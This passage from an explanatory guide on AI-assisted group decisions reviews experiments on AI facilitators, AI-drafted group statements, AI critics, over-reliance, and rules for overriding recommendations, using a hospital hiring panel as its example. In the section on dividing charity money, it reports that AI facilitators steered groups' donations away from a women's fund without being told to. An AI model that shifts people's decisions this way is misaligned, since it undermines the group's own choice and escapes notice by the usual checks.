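| How to choose | Reasonable criteria | Most "exceptional" ratings |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when a score passed 70 |
| Instructed to challenge the favourite | No | Yes |
| Group counted as right if | A majority chose the best option | All members chose the best option |
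| Right without and with AI | 31% and 23% | 32.6% and 56.5% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The stronger model (GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o), the better timing and the challenges may each have helped. The starting opinions still seem the best guess, because they could also explain the private facilitators' success. If so, a facilitator would help the hospital's panel most when at least one member already leans towards the better finalist, and least when all three arrive convinced by the same recommendation.

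### Dividing real money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) covers AI facilitation of a task with no right answer, unlike the two tasks above. Groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. The two studies had 879 participants, including a few people who took part twice. In each of three rounds, each member divided a budget among three of the charities alone, discussed it with the group by text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more say over where the money went.

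The main study compared groups without a facilitator to groups with one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion. The other looked for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and mostly asked questions. Agreement rose by 28.9 points on a 100-point scale without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner, and these differences could be due to chance. Agreement had little room to improve because the typical unaided group already ended in complete agreement.

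People still preferred having a facilitator, and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues found no sign of this in the chats, where members' turns were about as unequal as before. The ratings after each round didn't show it either. People rated how heard they felt at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. A committee that asks its members whether they like the facilitator will probably learn little more than that they do.

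The facilitators also seem to have changed where some of the money went. Groups with the questioner gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than unaided groups did, and groups with the summariser gave it 3.8 points less (p < 0.001). The 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of the 33.3% each charity would get from an even three-way split. This is *steering*, a directional change in what a group decides, caused by the system that assists it. Nobody had told either facilitator to prefer one charity over another.

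Parisi and colleagues think facilitators steer groups through repetition. A facilitator restates the splits that members propose, and an unusual proposal that might have been forgotten becomes a number that everyone works from. In one chat from their other study, a member suggested 40% each for two animal charities and 20% for housing orphans. Another had put 50% on each animal charity and nothing on the orphans, but said he could "definitely change". The facilitator mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five messages over the next minute and a half, asked the members one by one whether they were comfortable with it, and announced a consensus that gave the orphans nothing.

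This explanation is plausible, but the chat does not prove it. All three members favoured animals from the start, one offered to move to 50/50 without being asked, and they were pleased with the result. The explanation also does not fit the main study well, because repetition should have had more effect with the summariser, yet the larger shift came from the facilitator that mostly asked questions. The whole analysis of steering was exploratory. Parisi and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect changes in agreement, not in the shares of particular charities, and they looked at nine charities under two facilitators. That many comparisons alone are unlikely to explain a p-value below 0.001, but another experiment is needed to establish the size of the shift and its cause.

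The finding is worth taking seriously because the usual checks would miss it. The groups agreed as much as before and liked the process, and no single group could have seen that its women's fund was a few points lower than it would have been. Detecting the difference requires comparing the groups' decisions with decisions made without the facilitator.

### When the AI has facts of its own

Some organisations go further and treat the AI as a member of the team, with its own information and opinion. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, where 81 teams of students met face to face to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

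Twenty-five teams of three people worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three worked with a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had all 40 facts. In the last 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only the 24 facts that person would have had. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| Team | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Three people | 28.0% |
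| Three people and a fully informed AI | 67.9% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 28.6% |

The fully informed Alex could see every fact, so it faced no hidden profile. It recommended the best candidate, and 79% of teams followed its recommendation. The partly informed Alex, like each human member, saw only some of the facts, and it recommended a wrong candidate. Only 41% of its teams followed the recommendation, so they were warier, but they did no better than people without AI. They asked Alex more questions and discussed at length the facts that only it had. Even so, all eight teams that chose correctly had a member who already preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

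The hospital's software resembles the partly informed Alex in that it has the application files but no information about the staffing crisis. Its recommendations sound the same as those of a fully informed system, so the panel should first ask what information it has. The experiment provides some support for this. Of the 28 teams with the fully informed Alex, 22 got it to list all its facts, and 18 of those chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. Better-organised teams may have been more likely to ask, and the list did not help when Alex had only some of the facts. Still, members can compare a list of facts with what they know, which they cannot do if the software gives only a candidate's name.

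### Letting AI write the group's position

An AI system can also draft a statement for the group to adopt. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the leading drafts. Members then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

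So the system runs an election using members' predicted votes before the members themselves vote, and they never see most of the drafts. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

The original experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest, but the AI took seconds to write its statements, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. When the research team repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the UK population, views again moved closer together, but only on certain topics.

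Whether this is fair to minorities depends on whether one looks at the statements or at people's positions. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that people's positions were more likely to shift towards the majority. A statement can represent an objection generously while the people who raised it give it up. They may have been persuaded, or they may have felt the matter was closed once their point was in the text.

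The voting rule can also cause difficulty. Suppose five ward staff are considering two statements about shift patterns. Three rank A first and B a close second. The other two rank B first and find A unacceptable. The machine's rule, the Schulze method, picks A by three votes to two, although all five could have accepted B. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that such a rule is wrong for finding common ground because it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues say that the rule can be changed, for instance to give minorities more weight. Somebody then has to choose the rule, and that choice belongs in the table of decision rights, alongside the criteria. In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh ask whether everyone should count equally when some have more at stake, as the nurses who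 will work the shifts do.

A critique in Communications of the ACM objects to the aim of optimising a statement for agreement. It argues that friction and emotional responses help people understand each other's values, and that such optimisation replaces this process with interaction with a machine. In a letter to Science (summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was.

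For a committee, the objection about friction is strongest when members have not yet talked. An AI draft of what they agree on could save an hour after they have already spent one disagreeing about what the ward needs. But if three members type in their opinions separately and approve the paragraph the AI returns, the one who knows about the staffing crisis may never be asked about it.

### Rules for an AI facilitator

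A facilitator should have no view on the answer, and its instructions should rule out suggesting candidates, figures or compromises unless the group asks for them. Telling it to be neutral is not enough. One of the facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini, had only been told to help the group explore how to split the money and reach an exact allocation. In one chat it opened with three possible splits "to seed the discussion". One member answered "option b" and another later said "option c", although all three members also proposed splits of their own. The facilitator averaged the members' figures and proposed the result four times, but the group ran out of time without agreeing.

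Its summaries should say who raised each point, and keep facts apart from proposals. For the hospital's panel, a summary might look like this:

| Point | Source | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended finalist has managed a similar budget | Application file | None |
| The other finalist kept a ward open during a staffing crisis | Panel member who worked with her | Three weeks, not three months |
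| Proposal: appoint the recommended finalist | Software; no member has proposed it yet | None |

When a summary attributes each proposal, one that a single person made once still looks that way, however often the summary appears. Members need a moment to correct the summary before the discussion moves on, and the facilitator should ask whether anything is missing, since an omission is harder to notice than a mistake. Some meeting software already lets participants edit its notes, but that protects only those who read them. None of these experiments tested attributed summaries, so the argument for them relies on the repetition that Parisi and colleagues describe and on common sense.

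Everyone should see the same summary. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, private facilitators were just as effective as a shared one, but people liked them less, and some complained that members were getting different messages. Members also can't correct errors in a summary they haven't seen. A private message makes more sense for encouraging someone who has gone quiet, because being singled out in front of colleagues may be unpleasant.

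The facilitator also needs a limit on how much it writes. In the less restrained of Parisi and colleagues' two studies, Gemini wrote 539 words in a typical five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. In the main charity study, the summariser was told to speak rarely and briefly, but it still wrote 186 words, while the members together wrote 128. The AI facilitator in the city experiment averaged 79 words a message, and participants found it more distracting than a human one. Córdova and colleagues' rules are a reasonable starting point: fewer than 75 words, only when there is a clear need, and never over someone who has just spoken. A committee could add that the facilitator may not write more than the average member, which would have been about 43 words in the main charity study.

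Finally, members should be able to read the facilitator's instructions and know who wrote them and what information the facilitator has. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample disclosure sheet for the Habermas Machine, explaining that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people already informed. A sheet for a meeting facilitator could fit on half a page and cover what prompts a summary, a nudge or a challenge, and whether the facilitator has been given the software's recommendation.

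Labelling a facilitator's challenge as routine may make it easier to ignore. The facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' experiment had instructions to sound natural and not to say what type of intervention it was making, so when it argued for a rival candidate, members could have taken this for its opinion. A panel that mistakes a routine challenge for advice is deferring to a system that has no view of the candidates, so the label should stay even if it makes the challenge a little weaker.

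## Keeping members' judgments independent

A facilitator can draw out disagreement only if members still disagree. If all three members of the hospital's panel adopt the software's recommendation, their three votes reflect only one opinion.

### What a shared assistant does to a vote

Suppose each member picks the better of two finalists 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

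0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% because two members can outvote the third's mistake.

Now give all three the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time. Each member follows it on a random half of decisions and uses her own judgment on the rest. When the assistant is right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the same formula gives the majority 0.939. When the assistant is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority gets only 0.282. Overall, the majority is right with probability

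0.7 × 0.939 + 0.3 × 0.282 = 0.742

If everyone always follows the assistant, there is only one judgment to count, and the panel is right 70% of the time.

| Members follow the assistant | Each member is right | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous | A unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 78.4% | 37% | 93% |
| Half the time | 70% | 74.2% | 53% | 84% |
| Always | 70% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

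No member gets worse at judging candidates, so testing members individually would not reveal the loss. The last two columns are more worrying for a chair because they show that as members rely more on the same assistant, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

If the assistant is much better, say right 90% of the time, a panel that always follows it beats three independent members by almost 12 percentage points. The panel can do slightly better by following the assistant unless all three members, judging separately, disagree with it. That rule is right with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.343 = 0.910. Accuracy rises by only one point, but the panel catches about a third of the assistant's mistakes. It can do this only if members reach their views before they see the assistant's answer.

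Members who vote separately can still make the same mistakes. If three members have read only the same half-page summaries, they will all miss whatever the software left out. Each of them also needs to read some of the original files.

### When to show the recommendation

A panel can fit the recommendation into its work in four main ways.

| Procedure | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Members read it, then discuss | It frames the discussion, and nobody can tell afterwards whose mind it changed |
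| Judgment first | Each member writes down a choice before seeing it | It takes longer, and people may cling to what they wrote |
| On request | Members see it only if they ask | People who are confident and wrong don't ask |
| Only on disagreement | A person and the system judge separately, and someone looks again if they differ | Nobody looks again at a mistake they both made |

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared two of these orders in teams. Master's students in groups of four solved 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Its first nine answers were correct, to build trust. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone, within a minute. "AI-first" teams then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. "Group-first" teams talked for one minute and agreed on an answer, then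 had another minute to revise it with the chatbot's advice. Another 22 students worked alone with the chatbot.

| | Right before seeing the AI's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Group-first teams | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Individuals with AI | – | 69.1% |

The AI-first teams started eight points ahead and finished four points ahead, so the group-first teams improved slightly more. The sample is far too small to show which approach is better. The paper reports six teams, though its error counts fit seven. Group-first teams relied on the chatbot less. They less often gave up a correct answer because of its advice, but more often rejected good advice, perhaps because a minute was too short to reconsider an answer they had just agreed on.

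In the group-first teams, members' own answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors in total. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the chatbot's advice, with another minute of talk, reduced them to about 19. These results fit poorly with Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion with peers helped most.

Members of both kinds of team had already written private answers, unlike a panel that opens the software's ranking first. The experiment is about whether members who have all committed to a view should talk before or after seeing the advice. A committee can choose either order, as long as it leaves enough time to consider the advice.

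### Making people think first

The evidence for writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's comes mostly from people working alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others decided first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such obstacles *cognitive forcing functions* because they push people to think before accepting a suggestion.

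The obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its reasons immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The obstacles also mainly helped participants who enjoy mental effort, so the members who most need help may benefit least.

Part of the effect was that people followed the AI less overall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing functions also reduced reliance on correct predictions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that different ways of presenting an AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

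Results since 2021 are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect on their judgments. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who were asked reflective questions examined the AI's suggestions more critically but still tended to follow wrong ones. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made people more inclined to accept the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can harm performance.

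Seeing the recommendation first can also occasionally make people think harder. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. One felt that somebody was watching and judging her decision. But seven comments are weak evidence that this effect offsets people's tendency to favor the first answer they see.

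Showing advice only on request is a possible compromise. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a person who works through each case alone and consults the AI only when unsure. The results improve as the strengths of the person and the AI complement each other more, though the simulation leaves out the extra work involved. This approach also depends on people knowing when they are unsure, and the overconfident participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment would often have seen no reason to ask for help.

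For a panel, a written first judgment is still worth the few minutes it takes. Even if it does not reduce over-reliance, it gives the chair three opinions that the recommendation has not influenced. Each member could write down her choice, how sure she is, and the fact that weighs most with her. The panel should use these notes to start its discussion, not to replace it. In the city experiment, every member's own facts pointed to the wrong city, so counting first judgments would have produced the wrong choice.

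### Looking again only when people and AI disagree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they differ, a second person decides. Some of the groups judging defendants did the reverse, letting the machine break their ties.

If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure is right with probability

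h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h = a = 0.7, accuracy is 78.4%, the same as for three independent members, because this is a majority vote with the AI as one of the three voters. The second person is needed only in the 42% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

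Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They combined answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. The second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

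Most of the difference came from correct advice that people didn't follow. People who received the AI's advice switched only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When people received the AI's advice and it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Under the procedure, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that wants people to catch a rare and dangerous recommendation should not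 choose a procedure on average accuracy alone.

The second person also has to be good at the task. In one dataset, where people spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, the procedure did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues recommend giving this role to the most skilled people, who are often expensive, because it takes less of their time. Nobody has yet shown how the procedure works in a live organisation, where the second person would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed.

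The hospital could use this method to screen applications, with a nurse manager and the software each sorting a file as "interview" or "reject". It works less well for the final choice because, with two finalists, telling the panel that the software's choice differs from theirs also reveals which candidate the software chose. The fresh review would have to come from someone outside the panel who has read both files but doesn't know what the panel or the software chose.

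### Appointing an AI as critic

If all the members agree, a panel can ask somebody to argue against them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 in this role. Their 350 participants, in 120 groups that started with three members each, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that excluded Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

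Some groups had no critic. In the others, the critic challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either asked three short questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion. In the version that replied, GPT-3.5 checked whether each new message contained an argument about the defendant, then whether that argument supported the critic's target. If it did, GPT-3.5 challenged the argument in a sentence or two.

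Only the critic that attacked RiskComp's prediction throughout the discussion clearly improved accuracy. Groups with this critic scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without one (p = 0.047), which is probably no more than seven percentage points. The study compared four critics against the same control group, so one result like this could easily be chance. Critics that attacked the majority made no detectable difference. The successful critic's gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendant that RiskComp had been trained on, so it helped least where the model was worst. The critic's instructions included RiskComp's prediction but nothing about the gap in the training data, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that supplying such information might help.

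The same groups were the least satisfied with their work, giving their own performance the lowest scores of any condition. They wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic and rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5 against 4.4). A committee that judged this critic by its members' satisfaction would have switched off the only version that seemed to work. Some of the dissatisfaction was justified, because the critics' messages were repetitive and included questions about facts that nobody had.

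The facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' study also challenged the group's favourite option, but it wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members to speak as well, so the results don't isolate the effect of the criticism.

### Speaking up for a minority

A critic might also make it easier for someone to disagree with her superiors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people in Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to choose whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. GPT-4o questioned the majority's view after about every eight messages, but the groups received no AI recommendation.

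People were more satisfied when the critic was used. Their ratings of the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 out of 7, and juniors' ratings rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Juniors' psychological safety also rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this could be due to chance. None of the options was the right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether decisions improved. One senior said the critic had been useful as a trigger, but that he increasingly ignored it.

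The critic in that experiment invented its own objections. For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), the same team built a version that could pass on the junior's. The junior sent an objection privately, and the AI reworded it and posted it as its own, mixed in with objections it had generated. The seniors did not know about this channel. The experiment covered 96 people in 24 groups. The juniors gave these ratings out of 7:

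| | No AI | AI critic | AI critic that also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it left them feeling less safe and more excluded. They waited up to eight messages for their point to appear, then watched the seniors dismiss it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across all conditions, the groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

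Each version of the AI was tested with only 12 juniors, so these scores are rough. The juniors' scores with the plain critic match those in the 2025 paper, so the second study appears to include the first study's groups and does not independently confirm its result.

### Staged and real dissent

Chiang and colleagues cite research by Nemeth and others (2001), which found that dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it, and that people appointed to play the critic struggle to reproduce this effect. *Improving deliberation* describes the research on human devil's advocates as mixed. Using an AI spares a colleague from playing an unpopular part, but it doesn't make the dissent sincere, because members know the AI would have argued the opposite if the group had preferred the other candidate.

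In the relay experiment, the junior's objection was sincere, but it looked to the seniors like another routine challenge from a machine. They couldn't ask her why she held that view, and she couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers.

A critic's conviction matters less when the critic is questioning a recommendation, because the answer to a question like "Did the software have any information about the staffing crisis?" doesn't depend on who asks it. This may be why critics who challenged RiskComp seemed to do better than critics who challenged the majority, though the difference was uncertain (p = 0.064).

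The panel should therefore check the written judgments for a real dissenter, someone who prefers the other finalist, before it appoints an artificial one. If there is one, she should make her case first, in her own words, and the chair should ask what evidence would settle the matter. If there isn't, an AI critic is a reasonable substitute, provided that it is instructed to challenge the software's recommendation and told what information the software lacked. Anonymity helps little in a panel of three, because colleagues can usually guess who wrote an unsigned note.

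### Checking an answer you have already seen

A member who doubts the recommendation may look into it herself. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave their probabilities again.

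GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% after doing research, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although the overall shift towards its answer was smaller when it was wrong.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no problem. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are wrong and searching exposes 10 of these. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so a careful checker should raise her confidence in each of them from 75% to 83%. But her average confidence across the 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%, because she now rejects 10 of them. In the experiment, participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose. Unless the material online was misleading, they gave too much weight to what they found.

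Their comments suggest that many treated the absence of a contradiction as proof. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." On a difficult legal question, a beginner could fail to find such reasoning in 20 minutes even if it existed.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They answered correctly 73% of the time, no better than the other participants. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a beginner towards the right one. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

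The participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. They all saw its answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show that researching first would have worked better. Still, it shows that "a member looked into it" is weak evidence that a recommendation is sound.

A better check would be for one member to call both finalists' referees and ask them the same questions before she learns which finalist the software recommends. If she already knows, she should first write down what she would expect to find if the recommendation were wrong, then look for it. If the stated reason is that a finalist "lacks strategic vision", for example, she might look for a plan the finalist wrote for her last ward that the hospital went on to use. If she finds no such evidence, she should also say whether her sources would have known about it, because a referee who never worked with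 the finalist on planning can't confirm the claim just by not contradicting it.

Checks also have to be easier than redoing the whole job. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A recommendation meets that condition if it links each claim to a page in the application file, but not if it is just a fluent paragraph about leadership style.

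## Making, overriding and recording the decision

At some point the hospital's panel has to stop checking and name somebody. It may need rules for this last step, even though three people choosing between two finalists cannot tie if they all vote. One member could be ill, or the chair could ask the member who used to work with a finalist to give her evidence but not vote. The two remaining voters may still disagree at the deadline.

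The panel could agree on these rules when it sets its criteria, before anyone opens a file:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who votes? | Panel members, by name. The software, the facilitator and the HR officer have no vote. |
| What do they vote on? | "Appoint A", "appoint B" or "appoint neither" |
| What if they tie? | They name a fact that would settle it, check it and vote again within two days. After a second tie, the director of nursing decides. |
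| What if nobody acts by the deadline? | No offer goes out, the acting manager stays, and the matter passes to the director. |
| Who can reopen the decision? | The director, if someone brings a new fact or shows that the panel broke its own rules |
| What do they write down? | The choice, the reasons, any dissent, and what nobody checked |

A motion to "accept the recommendation" would let the group vote on only one of the two candidates. Romer and Rosenthal's voters similarly could only accept or reject a single budget.

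### Ties and missed deadlines

Letting the software break a tie can be reasonable. If the software and the two members are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the panel is right 78.4% of the time, the same as a panel of three such members. If a coin toss broke ties instead, the panel would be right 70% of the time.

Letting the software's recommendation break ties works much less well if one of the two members has already been persuaded by it. Suppose one member always adopts the recommendation. The other member can then only agree with it or create a tie, and the panel adopts the recommendation either way. Her vote has no effect, even though a split panel has formally followed its tie rule.

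A group should therefore use this rule only if members commit to their votes before they see the recommendation. It should also adopt the rule before it knows which candidate the software favours. Otherwise, the member who wants the recommended finalist will support the rule, the other will oppose it, and they will tie again. The group judging defendants that agreed to "go with the machine" did so when everybody already knew what the result would be.

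A missed deadline is a worse reason to adopt the recommendation, since the panel may not have considered the candidates at all. If the panel needs all three members present and each independently misses one meeting in ten, at least one will be absent 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Adopting the recommendation each time would leave more than a quarter of the appointments to the software. A member who liked the recommendation could also get it adopted by missing the meeting.

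However, doing nothing is not always the safe default. Leaving a ward with its acting manager for another week does little harm, but waiting for a committee to discuss a possible case of sepsis could kill the patient. When delay is dangerous and the action is easy to undo, a group can reasonably decide beforehand that the action will go ahead unless someone objects, provided the group names the person who will get the alert and can reverse it.

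The managing director of Deep Knowledge, the Hong Kong firm with the AI "board member", said its board had agreed to make no positive investment decision unless the algorithm corroborated it. Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this apparent veto hard to reconcile with collective decision-making. (Bell is the Chief Justice of New South Wales, but this was a public lecture, not a ruling.) The algorithm could block an investment but not make one, so it had less power than a tie-breaker. The hospital's software can also block an offer letter, but a person can lift the hold.

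Reopening a decision also needs limits. Good reasons to reopen it include a problem with the winner's nursing registration or the discovery that a member relied on a chatbot without telling the others. A new ranking from the software is not a good reason, because someone who lost the vote could keep requesting rankings until one suited him. In Ali and colleagues' model, repeated rounds of proposals gave the setter her power. Once the winner has accepted the offer and resigned from her old job, the director should need an even stronger reason to reopen the decision.

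### The cost of an override

Suppose the software lets a member accept its recommendation with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it. Let V be the difference between a right and a wrong decision, so that overriding a wrong recommendation gains V compared with accepting it, and overriding a right one loses V. The form costs her c in effort. If she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability q, an override is worth qV − (1 − q)V − c to her, so she overrides only if

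(2q − 1)V > c

When V = 10 and c = 4, she would override only if q were above 0.7, compared with 0.5 without the form.

Suppose she has doubts about 100 recommendations, with q spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The form stops her from overriding the 40 for which q is below 0.7. About 24 of these are wrong and 16 are right, so accepting all 40 leads to about eight more bad decisions than overriding them all would. Her manager sees overrides fall from 100 to 60 and may conclude that she has come to trust the software.

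The threshold can be higher than this, because she does all the paperwork while the hospital gets most of the benefit. She may also expect more blame for a bad outcome after overriding a recommendation than after following one. If that extra blame counts as a loss of 10, the threshold rises to (10 + 10 + 4) ÷ (20 + 10) = 0.8.

| What she faces | She overrides if q is above |
|---|---|
| No paperwork | 0.5 |
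| A form for overriding | 0.7 |
| The same form, but she cares about only half of V | 0.9 |
| The same form, plus extra blame if the override is wrong | 0.8 |
| Equally long forms for overriding and accepting | 0.5 |

The form mostly deters members with moderate doubts, which a committee needs to hear. It does little to check overconfidence, people's main fault in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, because a member who is 95% sure will fill it in whether or not she has good reason to be sure.

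Asking for reasons for acceptance as well removes the imbalance. If accepting takes effort d, the condition becomes (2q − 1)V > c − d, and the threshold returns to 0.5 when c = d. The drawback is the extra time. If a form takes 20 minutes and the panel overrides 10 recommendations in 100, the forms take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If acceptances need one too, the total rises to more than 33 hours. People will then start pasting in the software's own explanation, so accepting will take little effort again.

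It is better to ask members which fact settled the decision and where they checked it, whatever they decide. At two minutes per decision, 100 decisions take the same 3 hours and 20 minutes. An organisation with thousands of decisions could ask for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances, but most of the imbalance would return, because explaining an acceptance would take, on average, a tenth of the time needed to explain an override. For a choice like the ward manager's, asking every time is practical.

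### What *ASIC v Bekier* decided

Courts sometimes have to read such records from company boards years later. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, sued eleven directors and executives of the Australian casino operator Star Entertainment over their handling of risks that included money laundering. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial.

On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court held that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care and diligence. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors and that ASIC did not appeal against the dismissal. In June the court ordered Bekier to pay $700,000 and Martin $400,000, and disqualified them for six and seven years (Halstead,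 Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* notes that both are appealing.

Two of the court's findings matter for anyone who relies on a recommendation. Non-executive directors may rely on management without verifying what it tells them, unless they know, or ought to know, facts that make this unsafe. Bekier could not use the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an honest and informed decision, because he had not consciously made a decision. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* calls this a decisive limitation of the rule.

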